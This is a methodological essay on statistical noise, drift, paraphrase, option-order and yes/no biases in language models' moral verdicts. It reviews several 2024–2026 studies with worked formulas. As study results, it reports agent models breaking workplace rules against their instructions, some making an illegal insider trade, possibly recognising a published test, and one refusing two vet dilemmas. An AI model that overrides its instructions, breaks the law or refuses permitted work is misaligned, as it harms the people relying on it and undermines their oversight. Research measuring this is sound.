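The noise floor is the disagreement that remains when nothing in the prompt changes. For two draws it is 2p(1 − p). Some researchers make three draws instead and count how often they fail to be unanimous. To find that probability, expand the cube of p + (1 − p), which equals 1:

1 = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)³.

The first and last terms are the probabilities of the two unanimous outcomes. The middle terms sum to 3p(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)], which equals 3p(1 − p).

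| Verdict rate p | Two draws differ | Three draws not unanimous | Five draws not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 63% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 27% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The three-draw floor is exactly one and a half times the two-draw floor, both for a single dilemma and for averages over many. Mixing them up can hide a real effect. Suppose a study finds that three draws of the same prompt fail to be unanimous on 12 percent of dilemmas. It then compares one draw of each original prompt with one draw of a paraphrase, and 12 percent of those pairs also differ. The second comparison uses two draws, so its floor is 8 percent, and resampling leaves a third of the disagreement unexplained. Using the three-draw floor of 12 percent instead would make the paraphrases seem to have no effect.

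With more than two possible verdicts, the ratio can be smaller. Three draws form three pairs, and at least two pairs disagree whenever the draws are not unanimous. The three-draw floor is therefore at most one and a half times the two-draw floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's floor uses three draws and five possible verdicts.

Estimating the floor from a few draws also needs a correction. Putting the observed rate into 2p(1 − p) gives a result that is too small on average, by a fifth with five draws. Multiplying by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of draws, removes the bias. The share of all pairs of draws that disagree equals this corrected estimate.

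### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Setting the temperature to zero mostly hides the sampling component rather than removing it. Suppose the rates in the invented table come from one-token answers at a temperature of 1. At zero, every rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0. Four of the eight prompts would then always yield "permissible", three never would, and the last is an exact tie.

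The sampling variance is gone from the data, but the variance between prompts has risen from 0.0575 to between 0.23 and 0.25, depending on how the tie is broken. A researcher would attribute all the variation to wording and order, although at a temperature of 1 sampling accounts for more than three quarters of it. She also couldn't tell a rate of 0.51 from one of 0.99.

Fixing the seed has a similar drawback. A seed is the number that starts the software's random number generator, and reusing it repeats the random picks. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call the result "fixed randomness", because the output repeats but is still a single draw. They had three models choose the best of five answers to reasoning questions, 100 times each, and changed only the seed. Agreement among the models ranged from 0.17 to 1 across the repetitions, and half the values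 lay between 0.40 and 0.47. The questions were not moral ones, but a researcher who fixes the seed for a moral survey also risks getting a repeatable but untypical result.

Models that run on a company's servers can vary even at temperature zero. Libert and colleagues gave seven models the same scenario about misconduct at work, 300 times per model at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. The share of calls in which a model broke the rules varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between repeated runs, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. One model broke the rules in 5 percent of calls at temperature zero and 53 percent at 0.6.

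Ordinary sampling explains variation of that size at temperatures above zero, since six runs of 300 calls typically span about 7 points when the rate is near 0.5. It does not explain the variation at temperature zero, where the share was 5 percent. That share would have been 0 or 100 percent if identical prompts had always produced identical answers.

Rounding is a likely cause. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply may then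 differ too.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Where Wasson and colleagues' method of reading the first token's probabilities is available, one call can replace any number of draws. The token's probability is the verdict rate, with no sampling error. The researcher has to add up the probabilities of all tokens that count as the same answer, such as "A" with and without a space in front, and decide how to treat the remaining tokens. If "A" has probability 0.5, "B" has 0.2 and openings such as "I can't" have the remaining 0.3, the rate for A among valid answers is 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. The probabilities must be for the same temperature as the draws they replace.

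Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, compared token probabilities with sampled answers on two downloadable models. If the two methods agree, the log-odds of the sampled shares rise one for one with the log-odds of the token probabilities. They did for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano. For Alibaba's Qwen3.6, the slope was 1.11, which would turn a token probability of 0.7 into a sampled share of about 0.72. This 2-point difference is smaller than the standard error from 100 draws.

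If the model reasons first, no single call reveals the verdict rate, which is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

verdict rate = sum over all traces of (probability of the trace × probability of the verdict after it).

A trace is the text of the reasoning. In Maria's case, a model might start from the value of honesty with probability 0.4, from the happy marriage with probability 0.3, and from the thought that this is none of Maria's business with probability 0.3. If the first opening always leads to "tell" and the other two always lead to "say nothing", the verdict rate for "tell" is 0.4, but the probability of the word "tell" at the end of any one trace is 0 or 1. Averaging these final probabilities over many traces would give the right rate, but it would take as many traces as counting the verdicts. At temperature zero the model would always follow the most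 likely opening and answer "tell", which is the less common verdict when traces are sampled.

Turning reasoning off to read a model's probabilities measures different behavior from the model's behavior with reasoning on. Huang also had models rate the two courses of action in each dilemma and fitted a curve for how quickly the verdict rate rises as the gap between the ratings grows. The Qwen model's curve was almost twice as steep with reasoning on. For a gap of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, the fitted curves imply a verdict rate of 0.75 without reasoning and 0.89 with it. A single setting can also mix the two conditions. With reasoning set to "low", OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did no reasoning in 60.5 percent of calls.

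### Asking again hours or weeks later

Draws made minutes apart usually differ only through sampling. Draws made weeks apart may also differ because the company has changed the model while keeping its name, which researchers call drift. If the verdict rate is p₁ in the first session and p₂ in the second, the chance that one draw from each will disagree is

p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + (p₁ − p₂)².

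The first two terms on the right are the average of the two sessions' own noise floors, and drift adds only the square of the shift. If the rate moves from 0.5 to 0.7, the noise floors average 46 percent and disagreement between the sessions is 50 percent. Disagreement between single answers is therefore a weak test for drift. Comparing the rates works better but still takes many draws. With 100 draws per session and rates near 0.5, the difference due to chance is as large as 14 points within the range that covers 95 percent of comparisons.

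In the shortest retest covered here, *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues had six chat models rate how wrong the behaviour was in 90 short vignettes on a five-point scale, five times within five hours. They measured stability with an intraclass correlation, which in this design is roughly the share of variance in single ratings that comes from differences between the vignettes. The correlation ranged from 0.51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.77 for GPT-4.

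These models are old, and the study did not isolate resampling because the vignettes came in a new order each time within a continuing conversation, so earlier answers could affect later ones. Oliver and colleagues report a temperature of zero, but they used the public chat pages, which usually have no such setting. The correlation also depends on how varied the cases are, as the coefficients of generalizability theory do, so Gemini's value of 0.05 for the disloyalty vignettes may partly reflect how similar its ratings of them were.

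Huang retested newer models with exactly the same prompts, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1 with reasoning off. The prompts came from a set of 20 established dilemmas, including assisted suicide and who may stay in an overcrowded lifeboat.

| Model | Time between draws | Pairs compared | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% |
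| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% |

Luna's 14.4 percent disagreement could come from a model that splits 92 to 8 on every prompt, or equally from one that splits evenly on 29 percent of prompts and never varies on the rest. Only repeated draws of each prompt can distinguish the two. Sampling seems a better explanation than drift, since Luna's answers agreed no less often after about 14 days (85.7 percent) than after about three (82.5 percent, from only 126 pairs). Its average stance on questions offering a choice between two actions moved by just 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, although opposite shifts on different dilemmas could cancel out.

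The agreement figures may be somewhat too high. They exclude between 19 and 26 percent of the repeated prompts because at least one of the two replies contained no usable answer, and verdicts on those prompts may have been less stable.

Finer rating scales leave more room for variation. When Huang asked for ratings from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, all the repeats of a question, usually four or five, gave the same number in only 40 percent of cases. This figure ranged from 9.5 to 78.5 percent depending on the model and its settings. These results are not comparable with the 97.5 percent for Haiku, because they involve more draws as well as more possible answers.

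One of the other models shows signs of drift. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the same name over seven weeks, but its pull towards the option printed first changed by 0.09, based on 11 matched groups of prompts. Huang normally expresses such pulls on a scale from −1 to 1. The model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about vets between rounds of data collection. An outside researcher cannot tell whether the company changed the model itself or the software around it.

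A prompt can also change without the researcher noticing. Huang gathered ratings from Gemini 3 Flash directly and through a separate client program. The two sets of stances had a correlation of only 0.70 and differed by 0.34 on average, again on a scale from −1 to 1. Huang attributes this to extra text that the program sent with each question. Logging the full request, not just the question, would reveal such additions if the program adds them on the researcher's own computer.

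Researchers who compare wordings can guard against drift by sending all the wordings in a mixed order over a short period. If they send wording 1 in July and wording 2 in August, any drift will look like an effect of wording. Huang acknowledges this problem in a comparison of reasoning levels for Sonnet 4.6, where the answers with maximum reasoning came about two weeks after the others.

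## How much rewording changes the verdict

Suppose a researcher samples ten verdicts from a model for each of five identical copies of a prompt. If the true verdict rate is 0.5, the highest and lowest of the five estimated rates will be about 37 percentage points apart on average. Five paraphrases would show the same gap even if rewording had no effect. The raw spread between wordings therefore overstates the effect of wording, and the researcher has to subtract the part that comes from sampling.

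### Subtracting the sampling noise

Sampling errors are independent of the real differences between wordings, so the two variances add up:

variance of the observed wording means = real variance between wordings + sampling variance of a wording mean.

The researcher can calculate the left-hand side from her data and estimate the last term from the number of draws. Suppose now that each of the eight rates in the invented table about Maria's silence comes from ten draws.

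1. Average each wording over both orders, so that order cannot contribute to the differences. The invented means are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3.
2. Calculate their variance. With the four wordings treated as a sample, it is 0.0433.
3. Estimate the variance of a single draw. The average of p(1 − p) over the eight cells is 0.19, and the usual correction for ten draws, a factor of 10/9, raises it to 0.211.
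4. Divide by the number of draws behind each wording mean. Two orders with ten draws each make 20, and 0.211 / 20 = 0.0106.
5. Subtract: 0.0433 − 0.0106 = 0.0328, or about 0.033.
6. If the result is negative, replace it with zero.

The square root of 0.0328 is 0.18, so wordings in the invented pool typically lie 18 points from the pool's average. Without the correction, the figure would be 21 points. If the same rates had come from 100 draws per cell, step 5 would subtract only 0.001.

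The correction removes the sampling noise, but it can't make up for having too few wordings. If the wordings' true rates were normally distributed, the variance of a sample of four would fall between 0.07 and 3.1 times the pool's variance 95 percent of the time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same problem in simulations of language models that score responses. With three phrasings of the scoring instruction, the estimates were right on average but varied widely between simulated studies. In one simulation, the scoring model never varied under a fixed phrasing, but the variance between phrasings was 0.177.

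### Three dilemmas in five paraphrases

Libert and colleagues used this kind of correction in an experiment on nine models. Each model played an agent, a program that acts by calling software tools, in a scripted situation that led to a single decision. There were three dilemmas:

- **Chemical spill.** The agent detects a leak at an industrial plant. Its instructions tell it to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemicals escape.
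- **Sales.** The agent has to point out when a customer's plan does not meet their needs. A confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because of the cost.
- **Privacy.** Someone thinking of joining a financial service asks about its data policies. The agent has instructions to be helpful but to link to the policy instead of explaining it.

A program recorded whether the agent intervened, recommended the upgrade or disclosed the detail.

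The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma at each of five levels of stakes, which gave 25 prompts per dilemma. The spill ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and the price of the upgrade rose to half the customer's monthly pension. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, or 2,500 times per dilemma. Higher stakes can be a good reason for a different verdict, so the researchers compared paraphrases only within the same level.

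At each level they calculated the variance of the five rates, subtracted the sampling variance and replaced negative results with zero. They then averaged over the levels and converted the result into a stability score:

S = 1 − √(average corrected variance / 0.30).

The 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have. It occurs when two of them are 0 and the other three are 1. The mean is then 0.6, the squared distances from it sum to 1.2, and dividing by four gives 0.30. S is therefore 1 if the paraphrases make no difference and 0 if they split the verdicts as evenly as possible between the extremes. With four wordings the maximum is 0.33, so the invented table would score 1 − √(0.0328 / 0.333), or 0.69.

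Replacing negative values with zero at every level makes the score slightly too harsh, because noise can then only lower it. A model with a true rate of 0.5 on every prompt is perfectly stable but would score about 0.96 on average.

For each model, Libert and colleagues also report the largest gap between two paraphrases at any one level of any dilemma.

| Model | Largest gap between paraphrases (points) |
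|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88 |
| GLM 5.1 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 46 |

Each gap is the largest of fifteen, one for each level of each dilemma, and includes sampling noise. With 100 draws per prompt and rates near 0.5, noise alone would produce a largest gap of about 20 points. Even Mistral's gap of 46 points is well above that. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap of 99 points means that it almost always took the action under one paraphrase and almost never under another with the same stakes.

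The worst case is a poor guide to the usual effect of rewording. Llama's stability on the privacy dilemma was 0.59, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 22 points between paraphrases, and Gemini's on the sales dilemma was 0.76, or 13 points. In the chemical dilemma, rewording hardly changed some models' verdicts. Llama's overall score there was 1.00. That score combines stability with three other measures, and it would have been lower if the paraphrases had affected Llama's verdicts.

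Three dilemmas are too few to show how common large effects are, as the researchers acknowledge. Five paraphrases are also a small sample of the possible wordings, and crossing them with five levels of stakes adds no new paraphrases. Libert and colleagues say that the paraphrases keep every morally relevant feature and every number, but describe no independent check of this.

### Two studies with little change

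Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on ten dilemmas, each written in two ways. Each model answered with its reasoning on and with it off or at the minimum. Madur took the majority verdict from three draws for each version. In both settings, every model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine of the ten dilemmas. Across all models and settings, the verdict changed between versions in six of 100 comparisons.

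Madur expected more reversals and rejected that hypothesis, but ten pairs are weak evidence against it. The 95 percent intervals extend about 20 points in either direction. A model that reverses its verdict on a fifth of such pairs would still keep it on at least nine out of ten 38 percent of the time.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used many more paraphrases. Its prompts describe a person or animal at little risk and an object that will soon be damaged, and ask which to deal with first. In one, steady rain is falling on a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The researchers wanted to know how often a model puts the person or animal first even though the object is at greater risk.

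The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of the 285 prompts once, with instructions to keep all the facts and the order of the two actions, and to add no hazards or moral rules. Two other models then separately judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped a rewrite if either judge rejected it on any point, which left 262. They read 50 of these themselves and found no change of meaning.

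Four of the study's nine models answered each rewrite four times. The table gives the share of answers that put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

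All four intervals include zero. Li and colleagues conclude that their results are robust to these particular rewrites but caution that other rewording might have an effect. They reused their earlier answers to the original prompts, so the measured change would also include any drift in the models between the two rounds.

### Shifts that cancel in the average

Li and colleagues' averages measure something different from Libert and colleagues' gaps. Rewording can shift the verdicts on all dilemmas in the same direction or affect each dilemma differently. In the equation for a survey with shared instructions, I is the shift common to all dilemmas, and DI, the interaction, is the shift specific to one dilemma.

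In the invented example, instruction 1 gives rates of 0.8 for Maria's silence and 0.6 for the padded expenses claim, an average of 0.7. Suppose instruction 2 gave 0.6 for Maria's silence and 0.8 for the claim. The average would still be 0.7, so reporting only the average would hide the effect of wording. But each rate would have changed by 20 percentage points, and the model would now judge the padded claim more leniently than Maria's silence.

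Like slanted paraphrases, shifts that differ by dilemma tend to cancel in the average. If the shifts are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their average over N dilemmas has a standard deviation of σ/√N. For 262 independent dilemmas and a σ of 20 points, that is 1.2 points. But Li and colleagues' 262 prompts are variants of just 34 scenes, and prompts from the same scene may well shift together. If each scene moved up or down by 20 points at random, the average change would stay within about 7 points of zero 95 percent of the time. All four changes in the table are within that range, so the averages cannot rule out large shifts on individual scenes.

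Li and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling the 34 scenes, so a wide interval means that the change varied a lot between scenes. For Jev 1.13, a model that chooses between set options instead of writing text, the width implies that the changes had a standard deviation of roughly 40 to 50 points across scenes. The same rough calculation gives about 10 points for DeepSeek, most of which sampling could produce with some thirty draws per scene. These figures assume scenes of similar size, but they suggest that rewording had a large effect on some of Jev's choices, even though the average change was −5.6 points.

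GLM 5.3 Flash put the living creature first at least once in four draws on 105 of the 262 original prompts. It also did so on 105 of the paraphrases, but the matching counts do not show whether these were paraphrases of the same prompts.

To measure the shifts on individual dilemmas, a researcher has to square each one before averaging, so that rises and falls no longer cancel. Squaring also turns sampling noise into apparent change, so the noise has to come off again. For two wordings with R draws each and observed rates p₁ and p₂, the corrected squared shift is

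(p₁ − p₂)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (R − 1).

For a single dilemma with four draws per wording, the squared difference in verdict rates minus the part expected from sampling is too imprecise to use. Rates of 0.75 and 0.25, for example, give 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, with a very large margin of error. The average of these estimates over a few hundred dilemmas is usable. The researcher should keep negative estimates in that average, because replacing them with zero would leave sampling noise in it. Subtracting the square of the average shift between wordings then leaves roughly the part of the wording effect that varies by dilemma.

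Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found such cancelling shifts in questions that have correct answers. They gave 13 models paraphrased questions about facts and mathematics, and compared the result for the original wording with the majority result over all wordings. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9 percent by both methods, but its result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed on 23 percent of the questions. The researchers always had the models pick the most likely token, so the underlying rates may have shifted less than these results suggest. The models were also mostly small or old, and newer ones may be steadier.

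### Why the results differ

The choice of measure is one possible reason why some researchers find large effects of wording and others find small ones. Those who find large effects may also have used dilemmas that are closer to a tie for the model, changed more of the text, or used paraphrases that differ in meaning.

Rewording shifts the verdict more when a dilemma is close to a tie, as the log-odds examples showed. Most of Madur's dilemmas seem to have been far from a tie. For every model and setting, the three draws disagreed on at most seven of the 100 scenarios in the full study, and all five models gave the same majority verdict on 79. Many of the scenarios were classics, such as the runaway trolley, that were almost certainly in the models' training data. However, three of the five models ran at a temperature of zero, which would hide most of the variation between draws.

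Libert and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the policy detail nearly every time at every level of the privacy dilemma, so rewording could have made almost no difference there, and the model's 99-point gap between paraphrases must come from one of the other two dilemmas. But closeness to a tie cannot by itself explain a gap that large. A shift of 1 in log-odds moves an evenly balanced dilemma by 23 points, while moving a rate from 1 to 99 percent takes a shift of 9.2. A test using only one of the two paraphrases would have found the model giving the same verdict almost every time.

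A model can average near 0.5 even if it always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, as long as its verdict changes between paraphrases. In the privacy dilemma, six of the nine models had averages roughly between 0.28 and 0.72. Libert and colleagues infer that the same prompt gets opposite verdicts about half the time, but they averaged over paraphrases first, so these averages can't separate variation between runs of one prompt from variation between paraphrases.

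The amount of changed text also seems to matter. In an additional experiment, Libert and colleagues took an existing scenario in which an agent can trade shares on inside information, and varied one kind of detail at a time, with 300 draws per variant. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (the variant makes no difference to the verdict) to 1 (the variant determines the verdict). For yes/no verdicts, V² is the share of the variance in single verdicts that lies between variants. The values below are averages over the four models that made the trade at least once.

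| What changed | V | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Share name, tool names, AI's name or manager's name | 0.11 to 0.16 | 1 to 3% |
| Company name or formatting | 0.20 to 0.25 | 4 to 6% |
| Wording and sentence structure, alone or with other changes | over 0.53 | over 28% |

The wording share in the invented table, 13 percent, would correspond to a V of 0.36. The other three models never made the illegal trade in 27,000 calls. This may reflect a firm verdict that the trade is wrong, or recognition of a published test. Rewording the story while keeping its structure cannot show which explanation is right.

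Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a model make much smaller edits to their Reddit posts, such as deleting one inessential sentence or changing the weather, and limited the edits to about a tenth of the text. Libert and colleagues' summary is that the verdicts were robust to such edits, but not to a change in point of view. But changing more of the text does not always have a larger effect. Li and colleagues' paraphrases rebuilt whole sentences, yet three of the four average rates moved by 3 points or less.

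Large effects also appear with checked paraphrases, so loose screening does not explain the pattern. Madur wrote the pairs alone, with no outside panel to check the scenarios, and found few reversals. Faghih and colleagues used an AI judge and a second program to test whether each version implied the other. People who checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs agreed that 92 to 98 percent asked exactly the same thing. The results still changed on up to 23 percent of the questions, several times more than the flawed pairs alone could easily explain.

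Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of measure. Libert and colleagues compared rates for individual prompts and reported the largest gap. Madur compared majority verdicts, which often stay the same when rates shift. If one wording has a rate of 1 and another 0.75, the majority of three draws is the same for both 84 percent of the time. Li and colleagues compared rates averaged over hundreds of prompts. The small effects in these last two studies therefore don't contradict the finding that some dilemmas are very sensitive to wording, but together they make it less likely that rewording reverses most verdicts or pushes them all in one direction.

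### When a paraphrase changes the case

If a paraphrase adds a fact, a model that responds to that fact can look sensitive to wording. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much small factual or emotional additions change models' moral judgments. They made short edits to 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios. The edits spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into relatives. Most of the average shifts among their 22 models were between 5 and 15 points, nearly always towards breaking the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of edit moved answers by 8 to 12 points.

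Suppose a model ignores wording completely, but one of four paraphrases of Maria's story calls the deceived wife her sister instead of her best friend. If this moves the verdict rate by 10 points, the variance between the four wordings is

0.1² / 4 = 0.0025,

and the researcher will report a wording effect with a standard deviation of 5 points that does not exist. In Libert and colleagues' design, a slip worth 15 points in one of the five paraphrases would lower a perfectly stable model's score from 1 to 0.88. Slips of this size can't produce a gap of 99 points, or even 46, although some edits may have much larger effects on a particular dilemma than they have on average. They could easily produce the whole of a small wording component.

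Errors in the paraphrases also may not cancel out across dilemmas. If the model that writes the paraphrases habitually adds vivid detail, it will push most of the verdicts the same way and produce an average shift. Li and colleagues guard against this by banning added hazards and moral rules. A researcher who finds an average shift should therefore check the paraphrases for a shared addition before concluding that the tested model is sensitive to style.

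## How option order and answer format change the verdict

Swapping two answer options adds no facts to a story, so researchers don't have to check whether it changed the moral case. "Comes first" also means the same thing in every dilemma, so they can measure whether, and by how much, a model favours the first option across all the dilemmas. Wordings have no natural direction, since the difference between wordings 1 and 2 of Maria's story is unrelated to the difference between wordings 1 and 2 of the next dilemma. Researchers therefore square wording differences and report a variance.

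With two options, order is a fixed facet, so the researcher uses both orders equally often and reports the signed difference between them, because a variance doesn't show the direction of the effect. In the invented table about Maria's silence, the variance component for order is 0.0225, and it would be the same if the model favoured whichever option came last.

### Flip pairs

Huang uses the term flip pair for two prompts that pose the same decision and differ in one feature of the answer format. Pick one verdict, here "permissible". Let p₊ be its rate when it has the feature, here coming first, and p₋ its rate when the other verdict has the feature. Then

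stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋.

The invented rates are 0.7 and 0.4, so the stance is 0.1 and the bias is 0.3. Both measures run from −1 to 1. The stance is the earlier 0.55 rescaled (2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1), and the positive bias means the model leans towards the first option. Squaring half the bias recovers the order component (0.15² = 0.0225). With ten draws for each of the eight prompts, the standard error of the bias is about 0.10, so eighty calls would show the direction of the bias but give only a rough estimate of its size.

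Solving the two equations for the rates gives

p₊ = (1 + stance + bias) / 2 and p₋ = (1 + stance − bias) / 2.

When the bias is larger than the stance in absolute value, the two rates lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so the more frequent verdict changes with the order. This happens in the invented table, where 0.3 is larger than 0.1. Because both rates must lie between 0 and 1, the stance also limits how large the bias can be. If the stance is 0.9, the bias cannot exceed 0.1, even if the format strongly affects the model's verdicts on other dilemmas.

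### Answering "no" to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reported a bias toward "no" in models' answers to yes/no questions. The news site 404 Media illustrated it with a case in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. In one version, the question is whether you leave the meeting to help; in the other, it is whether you stay rather than help. Anyone who has decided what to do should say "yes" to one and "no" to the other, but the models tended to say "no" to both.

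Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Newer models have since replaced these four. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the four older models also showed the yes-no bias in more natural, everyday dilemmas, and the human participants did not.

One possible explanation is a preference for doing nothing, since "no" often means leaving things as they are. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this preference in *OMIT the Action*, using 218 pairs of questions built from Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is there. In the first version, the friend will wait for an instruction, and the question is whether you will have him kill the deer. In the second, he is about to kill it, and the question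 is whether you will stop him. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

The researchers counted "no" to both questions in a flip pair as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. The pair's bias is the share of "yes" to both minus the share of "no" to both. Scoring each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0, then adding the two scores and subtracting 1, gives 1 for two yeses, −1 for two noes and 0 for consistent answers. The average of these results is the pair's bias.

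| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Bias towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | −0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | −0.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | −0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | −0.25 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | −0.19 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | +0.16 |

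Gemini 2.0 Flash has the lowest omission bias, but it is biased towards "yes" about as strongly as the larger Qwen model is biased towards "no". The signed difference also prevents random answering from being mistaken for omission bias. A model that answers every question at random will answer "no" to both a quarter of the time, but it will answer "yes" to both equally often, so the two shares cancel.

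These figures are probably higher than they would be for typical dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer from the standpoint of each of five moral philosophies and kept only the scenarios where its answers for at least two of them consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models answered "no" to both questions an average of about 30 percent of the time on the kept scenarios, compared with about 12 percent on the dropped ones.

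The design cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in every question. A third version could separate them by asking whether you will let the friend go ahead, so that "yes" means inaction.

### Splitting the bias into word and position

A model might answer "no" both to "Do you approve of Maria saying nothing? Answer only with yes or no" and to the same question with "oppose" in place of "approve". It may favor the word "no", favor the option that comes last, or tend to reject whatever a question proposes. All three tendencies produce the same reply, so flipping the question shows that a bias exists but doesn't identify its cause.

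Huang separated the three by changing each independently. Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas use Cheung and colleagues' story texts unchanged. In each, one course of action follows from weighing good and bad consequences and the other from a moral rule. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models under various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million calls. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about vets.

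Huang first tested each combination of verb ("approve" or "oppose") and answer order ("yes or no" or "no or yes"). The invented rates below show how often a model's answer favours Maria's silence, by approving of it or not opposing it.

| | "Yes" first | "No" first |
|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? (favourable answer: yes) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Do you oppose? (favourable answer: no) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bias towards "yes" | −0.5 | −0.1 |

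If only the word mattered, the bias would be the same in both columns. If only the position mattered, it would change sign, because "yes" moves from first place to last. So the word's part is the average of the two biases, and the position's part is half their difference:

word = (−0.5 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.3

position = (−0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = −0.2.

The two parts add up to the −0.5 that a researcher would have found with "yes" first. The invented model tends to answer "no" and, separately, to choose whichever option comes last. Its stance is 0.1 in both columns (0.3 + 0.8 − 1 and 0.5 + 0.6 − 1), so neither tendency affects it.

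Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest bias in Huang's study, −0.91. With that bias, it would answer "no" to both questions about 95 percent of the time on a dilemma where its stance is zero. The word "no" accounts for −0.70 of the bias and its position for −0.21, which implies that the bias would still be −0.49 if "no" came first. However, many of the model's replies contained no usable answer, and only 43 percent of the planned sets of four matched prompts were complete.

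### Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters

The word's part still combines two things, because in a yes/no question the word "yes" always goes with the affirmative verdict. Huang therefore repeated the questions with neutral labels, as in "Answer only with a single letter: A for yes or B for no". Half the prompts swapped the meanings of the letters. Crossing this with approve/oppose and with the order gives eight prompts. Each letter and each position then carries the affirmative verdict equally often, so a simple share is enough:

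verdict attachment = 2 × (share of affirmative answers) − 1.

Verdict attachment is a tendency to answer yes whatever form the question takes, or to answer no if the value is negative. The same formula gives the effect of the option's letter from the share of A answers, the effect of its position from the share of answers that choose the first option, and the stance from the share of answers that favour one course of action.

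| Model, reasoning off | Yes/no bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models have large biases from the answer word and its position, and almost no verdict attachment. GPT-5.6 Luna would pass an ordinary check with flipped questions, but when the answers are letters, it chooses the letter for the affirmative answer 71 percent of the time, whether the question asks if it approves of a course of action or opposes it.

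Huang thinks the yes/no format hides Luna's lean towards the affirmative verdict. For this to be right, the wording would have to pull Luna towards "no" by about 0.45, nearly cancelling that lean. Luna may instead lean towards the affirmative only when the answers are letters or other labels. The comparison between the two formats fits both explanations. The lean does not depend on the letters themselves, since Luna's value was +0.38 with the labels 1 and 2 and +0.39 with plus and minus signs.

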